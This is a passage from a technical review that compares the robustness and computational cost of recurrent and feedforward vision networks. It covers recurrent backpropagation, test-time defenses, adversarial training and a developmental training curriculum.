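which also settles at 2. The product $u\,h^*$ is 4, and this is the exact gradient of $h^*=x/(1-w)$. The method needs the settled activity but none of the steps that led to it, so its memory use stays the same however long the network runs.

Ordinary recurrent vision models often do not settle. Linsley, Ashok and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models* with a task that required tracing a dashed line through clutter. They scored how much a network's answer overlapped the correct line, with a maximum of 1. A recurrent network trained with backpropagation through time for six steps, the most that fit into 12 gigabytes of memory, scored 0.98. The same network trained with recurrent backpropagation scored no more than 0.71, worse than a feedforward control at 0.78. When the network trained for six steps was run for 40, it lost the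 line it had already traced. This is a problem for the idea that a recurrent network can simply run longer on difficult images.

Their solution, C-RBP, adds a penalty to the training loss that encourages small differences in the network's activity to shrink from one step to the next. With it, recurrent backpropagation reached 0.95 with about half the memory of training through time. It also allowed training for 80 steps, enough to trace longer lines on which the six-step networks did poorly.

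On a large photograph segmentation task, the benefit of more steps was much smaller. Backpropagation through time needed nearly 17 gigabytes of memory for five steps, which limited how many steps a model could use. C-RBP removed that limit, since it needed 12 gigabytes for 5, 10 or 20 steps. On the task's quality measure, the feedforward model scored 39.4, and a recurrent model trained with backpropagation through time scored 41.5 with three steps. Training with C-RBP and using 20 steps raised the score to 41.63, a gain of only about a tenth of a point.

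Linsley and colleagues did not test their networks against noise or adversarial attacks. Networks trained with the penalty generalized better to lines longer than those seen in training, which is a kind of robustness. But the penalty limits how much the network amplifies differences in its own activity, not differences in the image. The unit in the example halves any difference in its activity at each step, yet raising its input by 0.1 still raises its settled value by 0.2.

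Deep equilibrium models use the same mathematics, which their developers call implicit differentiation. Training them also takes no more memory as the number of solver steps grows, though it can take more computation. Yang and colleagues found that these models needed more steps to settle after adversarial training.

### The price of correcting activity at test time

A predictive-coding step takes more computation than a step with lateral connections. In Predify, each block runs a feedforward computation, a prediction and an error correction. If all three take equal computation, one time step takes about as much as three ordinary passes, so the example layer would need roughly 350 million multiply-adds per step instead of 116 million.

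By this estimate, the 15 steps that Choksi and colleagues used would require 45 passes on top of the first one. The real figure may be considerably lower, because a block can contain several layers while its feedback connection is much simpler. Even if the feedback took no compute, the total would still be 16 passes, which is a lot of compute for VGG16's small gain under noise.

Croce and colleagues measured the running time of the nine test-time defenses they attacked. Classifiers took 2 to 518 times as long to run with a defense as without it. The table compares these slowdowns with the change in robust accuracy under their attacks.

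| What the defense does before answering | Slowdown | Change in robust accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the activity through a neural-ODE layer | 2× | −1.7 |
| Alters the image to satisfy a discriminator | 4× | +4.9 |
| Alters the image to raise confidence in the first answer | 8× | 0 |
| Alters the image to satisfy another discriminator | 40× | −5.5 |
| Alters the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 46× | −2.0 |
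| Corrects the activity in each layer (closed-loop control) | 59× | +5.6 |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 176× | +33.7 |
| Alters the image to restore natural structure | 407× | −1.0 |
| Alters the image so that two transformed copies agree | 518× | +3.7 |

There is no sign that more computation brings more robustness. The only large gain took 176 times the computation, and the classifier was still far less robust than adversarially trained feedforward networks that need a single pass. Croce and colleagues warn that running times also depend on hardware and code, so small differences between these figures mean little. The 59-fold slowdown for closed-loop control is not far from the upper estimate for Predify, which works in a similar way.

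### Spending the effort on depth or training instead

The simplest alternative to recurrence is a deeper feedforward network. In occlusion studies, Maniquet and colleagues (2025) and Kang and colleagues (2026) found no clear advantage for recurrent networks over feedforward networks of similar size or greater depth. Deeper networks need more parameters, but extra storage is often easier to accommodate than extra delay.

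Adversarial training adds most of its extra computation during training. With ten rounds of PGD, each training update requires about ten additional forward and backward passes, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. The trained network then runs at its normal speed. For a recurrent network, the computation for each round of the attack is multiplied by the number of time steps, because every round runs through all of them.

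A third option is to change the images the network is trained on. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) based a training sequence on how human eyesight develops from birth to age 25. The images start out blurred and almost colorless, without the faint patterns a baby could not see, and gradually become normal. The network can be an ordinary ResNet-50, and it needs no extra computation once trained.

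The researchers tested the network on 16 types of corruption. At high severity, it was about twice as accurate as a ResNet-50 trained on normal images under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate when image quality was poor, for example from heavy compression. Both networks' training images also had the usual random changes, including some blur. The noise result is the most impressive, because the training sequence contains blurred and low-contrast images but no added noise. They used the balanced version of the method for these tests, which lost 4.3 points of accuracy on clean images from ecoset.

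Lu and colleagues tested whether the order of the images matters by training a control on the same degraded images in random order, which amounts to ordinary data augmentation. The network trained in chronological order relied more on an object's shape and less on its texture than the control did. This supports the idea that order matters, but it doesn't show how much of the robustness to corruptions depends on it. When the researchers applied the three changes separately, reduced contrast sensitivity contributed most to robustness, while blur and reduced color helped mainly with blurred and compressed images.

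The evidence on adversarial attacks is much weaker. Accuracy under the strongest PGD attack in the study rose from 11 to 39 percent, but the perturbation was only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of one brightness level and 1/31 of the usual 8/255. The study's "black-box attacks" add random noise, so they resemble corruptions more than perturbations computed to fool the network.

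Lu and colleagues compared their method with adversarial training, which took 4.62 times as much computing time. The adversarially trained networks did well against gradient-based attacks but worse on many corruptions, with about half the accuracy under the strongest impulse noise. The developmental sequence therefore seems to provide resistance to corruptions with less computing time. It can't yet replace adversarial training as a defense against attackers, since the top adversarially trained models on RobustBench keep over 70 percent accuracy at 8/255.

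The same study has only indirect evidence about large-scale pretraining. It tested whether models recognize abstract shapes hidden in scenes, such as a cat formed by the buildings of a city. GPT-4o found the shape in 15.2 percent of images and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2 percent, compared with 36.2 percent for the developmental network that relied most on shape. The version of the developmental network that kept its full accuracy on ordinary images found the shape in only 16.4 percent, about the same as CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the task involves neither noise nor attacks. The result shows that more data did not solve this shape-recognition problem, but it does not show how pretraining compares with recurrence for robustness.

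### Which comparisons hold computation equal

The studies that test robustness, rather than accuracy on clean images, differ in which resources they match:

| Study | Disturbance | Matched | Not matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greco and colleagues | Noise and transferred attacks | Parameters | Operations and effective depth |
| Maniquet and colleagues | Occlusion and clutter | Parameters, approximately | Operations |
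| Yang and colleagues | Adversarial attacks | Parameters | Operations |
| Calhas and Oliveira, retinal images | Eight corruptions | Parameters and number of passes | Feedback after the first step, which is what they tested |
| Lu and colleagues | Corruptions and small attacks | Architecture | Training images and order; no recurrent network |

Only Calhas and Oliveira tested models on corrupted images with computation held close to equal, and most of the differences they found were small. Spoerer and colleagues matched the number of operations more carefully but did not test robustness.

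None of these studies compares recurrent and feedforward networks at the same total computation for training and recognition, with the feedforward network's computation used for depth, pretraining, augmentation or adversarial training. They also don't test a recurrent network trained with the developmental sequence. That test would be useful because the sequence adds no computation during recognition, and the degraded early images might give the loops something to correct.
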